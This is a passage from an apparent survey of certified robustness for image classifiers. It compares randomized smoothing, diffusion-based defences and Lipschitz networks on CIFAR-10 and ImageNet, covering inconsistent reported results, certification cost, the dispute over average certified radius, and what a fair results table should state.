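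The choice of run can change the ranking. At radius 0.5, DDS with a ViT beats every noise-trained network that used no extra data if we take the run where it scores 63.0%, but it falls behind DRT and Boosting if we take the run where it scores 57.0%. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, DDS is 7 points ahead of DRT in the DensePure rerun and 5 points behind it in the 2025 rerun.

Errors can also enter when authors copy old results. For SmoothAdv without extra data on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, Carlini and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 38.3%, while Xiao and colleagues report 32.0% in the DensePure paper. Both say they took the figure from the original SmoothAdv paper. DensePure's 37.4% is slightly worse than the first figure and much better than the second. Chen and colleagues later copied the 32.0% from the DensePure paper, along with its results from rerunning DDS, although they say the figures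 in their table come from the respective original papers.

### Rows that no single classifier achieves

In the two main tables here, as in most published tables, a smoothing row may use different values of σ at different radii. For example, DensePure's CIFAR-10 row uses a classifier at σ = 0.25 for radii up to 0.75 and one at σ = 0.5 for radius 1.0.

| DensePure on CIFAR-10 | Clean | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
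|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three σ | n/a | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| σ = 0.5 only | 73.6 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 46.0 | 37.4 |

A defender who wants certificates up to radius 1.0 has to accept the scores in the second row. Hedayatnia and colleagues, who fine-tuned the small classifier on adversarial noise, list the same clean accuracy of 75.2% beside all four of their CIFAR-10 scores, so all four appear to come from one classifier, which must use at least σ = 0.5 to certify radius 1.0. At radius 0.5, DensePure leads this classifier by 1.8 points in the main table but trails it by 7.2 points when each method is limited to one classifier, even though DensePure uses outside images.

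The number of noise levels also matters. An extra σ can raise the best score but never lower it, so results from papers that search different sets of σ don't measure the same quantity. Carlini and colleagues explain that earlier papers stopped at three noise levels because of the computation, and that a diffusion model would have let them use others without training a new denoiser.

Lipschitz networks have no σ, but their maximum training radius is a similar setting. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for test radii of 0.14 and 1.0, setting the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The two-billion-parameter network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one.

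### What a certificate costs

The table compares the number of passes through the diffusion model needed to certify one CIFAR-10 image, because this number does not depend on the graphics card.

| Defence | Noisy copies | Diffusion passes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network | 100,000 | None |
| DDS, adversarial noise | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| DDS | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| DensePure | 100,000 | 40 million |
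| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 10,000 | 100 million |

Chen and colleagues report ten times as many passes for both DensePure and APNDC, so their comparison of the two still holds. With 100 noise levels, APNDC needs a quarter as many passes as DensePure, but its most accurate version needs two and a half times as many as DensePure.

APNDC therefore needs about a thousand times as many passes as DDS to achieve its lead at small radii. The gap is even larger between the two leading benchmark-only defences on CIFAR-10, because the small fine-tuned classifier needs only 10,000 passes. However, that classifier must be trained, while APNDC can use a public model unchanged.

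Running times are harder to compare, even when authors publish them. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds "per image" for DDS on ImageNet, at a batch size of 32. This almost certainly means 1.5 seconds per batch, in which case one certificate would take about eight minutes, close to the nine that Zhang and colleagues measured with a smaller classifier on a different card. If it meant 1.5 seconds per noisy copy, one certificate would take over four hours.

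Sun and colleagues give a more useful comparison, because they timed three methods on the same RTX 4090 card with 10,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image. Standard smoothing took 14.1 seconds per image, Multiscale 20.2 and their own dual scheme 22.6. Multiscale takes up to 42.2 seconds on an image that needs all three rounds of certification, while the dual scheme takes about the same time for every image.

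### Probabilistic and deterministic guarantees

In a test on 10,000 images, the usual error rate for smoothing allows at most 10 false certificates on average, or 0.1 percentage points, so it hardly affects a ranking. It could matter more in use, because a service that certifies a million images a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily on average, although an attacker would still have to find an image where the certificate fails.

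A Lipschitz network removes this risk but certifies far fewer ImageNet images. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, while the noise-pretrained ViT-L must certify at least 73.6%, because it certifies that share at radius 0.5. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where APNDC must certify at least 82.2% at radius 0.14 and the largest LipNeXt, which also used generated images, certifies 81.7%.

Hu and colleagues add that most smoothing results come from test sets of at most 1,000 images because of the computation required. That is true of most of the papers here, though Carlini and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set.

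### The dispute over average certified radius

The average certified radius is the mean certified radius over the whole test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which makes it an appealing summary. Hedayatnia and colleagues still used it in 2025, arguing that it indicates overall robustness while certified accuracy covers only specific radii.

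Sun and colleagues objected in 2024 that easy images dominate the average certified radius. To demonstrate this, they discarded hard training images, gave more weight to others according to their approximate radius, and pushed performance on easy images to the extreme. Their classifier had the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10, even though they had not trained it to be robust on the full range of images.

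They also object that the average depends strongly on the number of noisy copies. Drawing 100,000 copies instead of 10,000 would raise a perfect classifier's average by 19%.

The record that Hedayatnia and colleagues claim on MNIST illustrates this problem. Their average is 2.886 at σ = 1.0, and with their 10,000 copies no image can score above 3.20. The average is 90% of that maximum, so much of it reflects the number of copies. Their case for an overall measure is reasonable, but it does not resolve either objection.

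Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of pA instead, where pA is the share of a test image's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. A reader who knows σ could then work out the certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of copies. This would not cover Lipschitz networks, because they don't take a vote over noisy copies.

### What a fair table should state

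For each defence, a reader needs to know:

- which images every component learned from, including any generator or filter, and whether anyone changed a component's weights for the defence
- the image size and colour scale on which the authors measured the radius
- how many test images they used and how they chose them
- for smoothing, the number of noisy copies, the error rate and the radius formula
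- the clean accuracy and the full set of certified accuracies for each σ or separately trained network
- whether each score comes from the original paper or a rerun
- the number of network passes and the time per certificate on a named graphics card, along with any training the defender has to do
- whether the guarantee is probabilistic or deterministic.

The radius formula belongs on the list because *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reports that the full version is more accurate, especially at high noise. A defence could therefore improve its results at large radii just by switching formulas.
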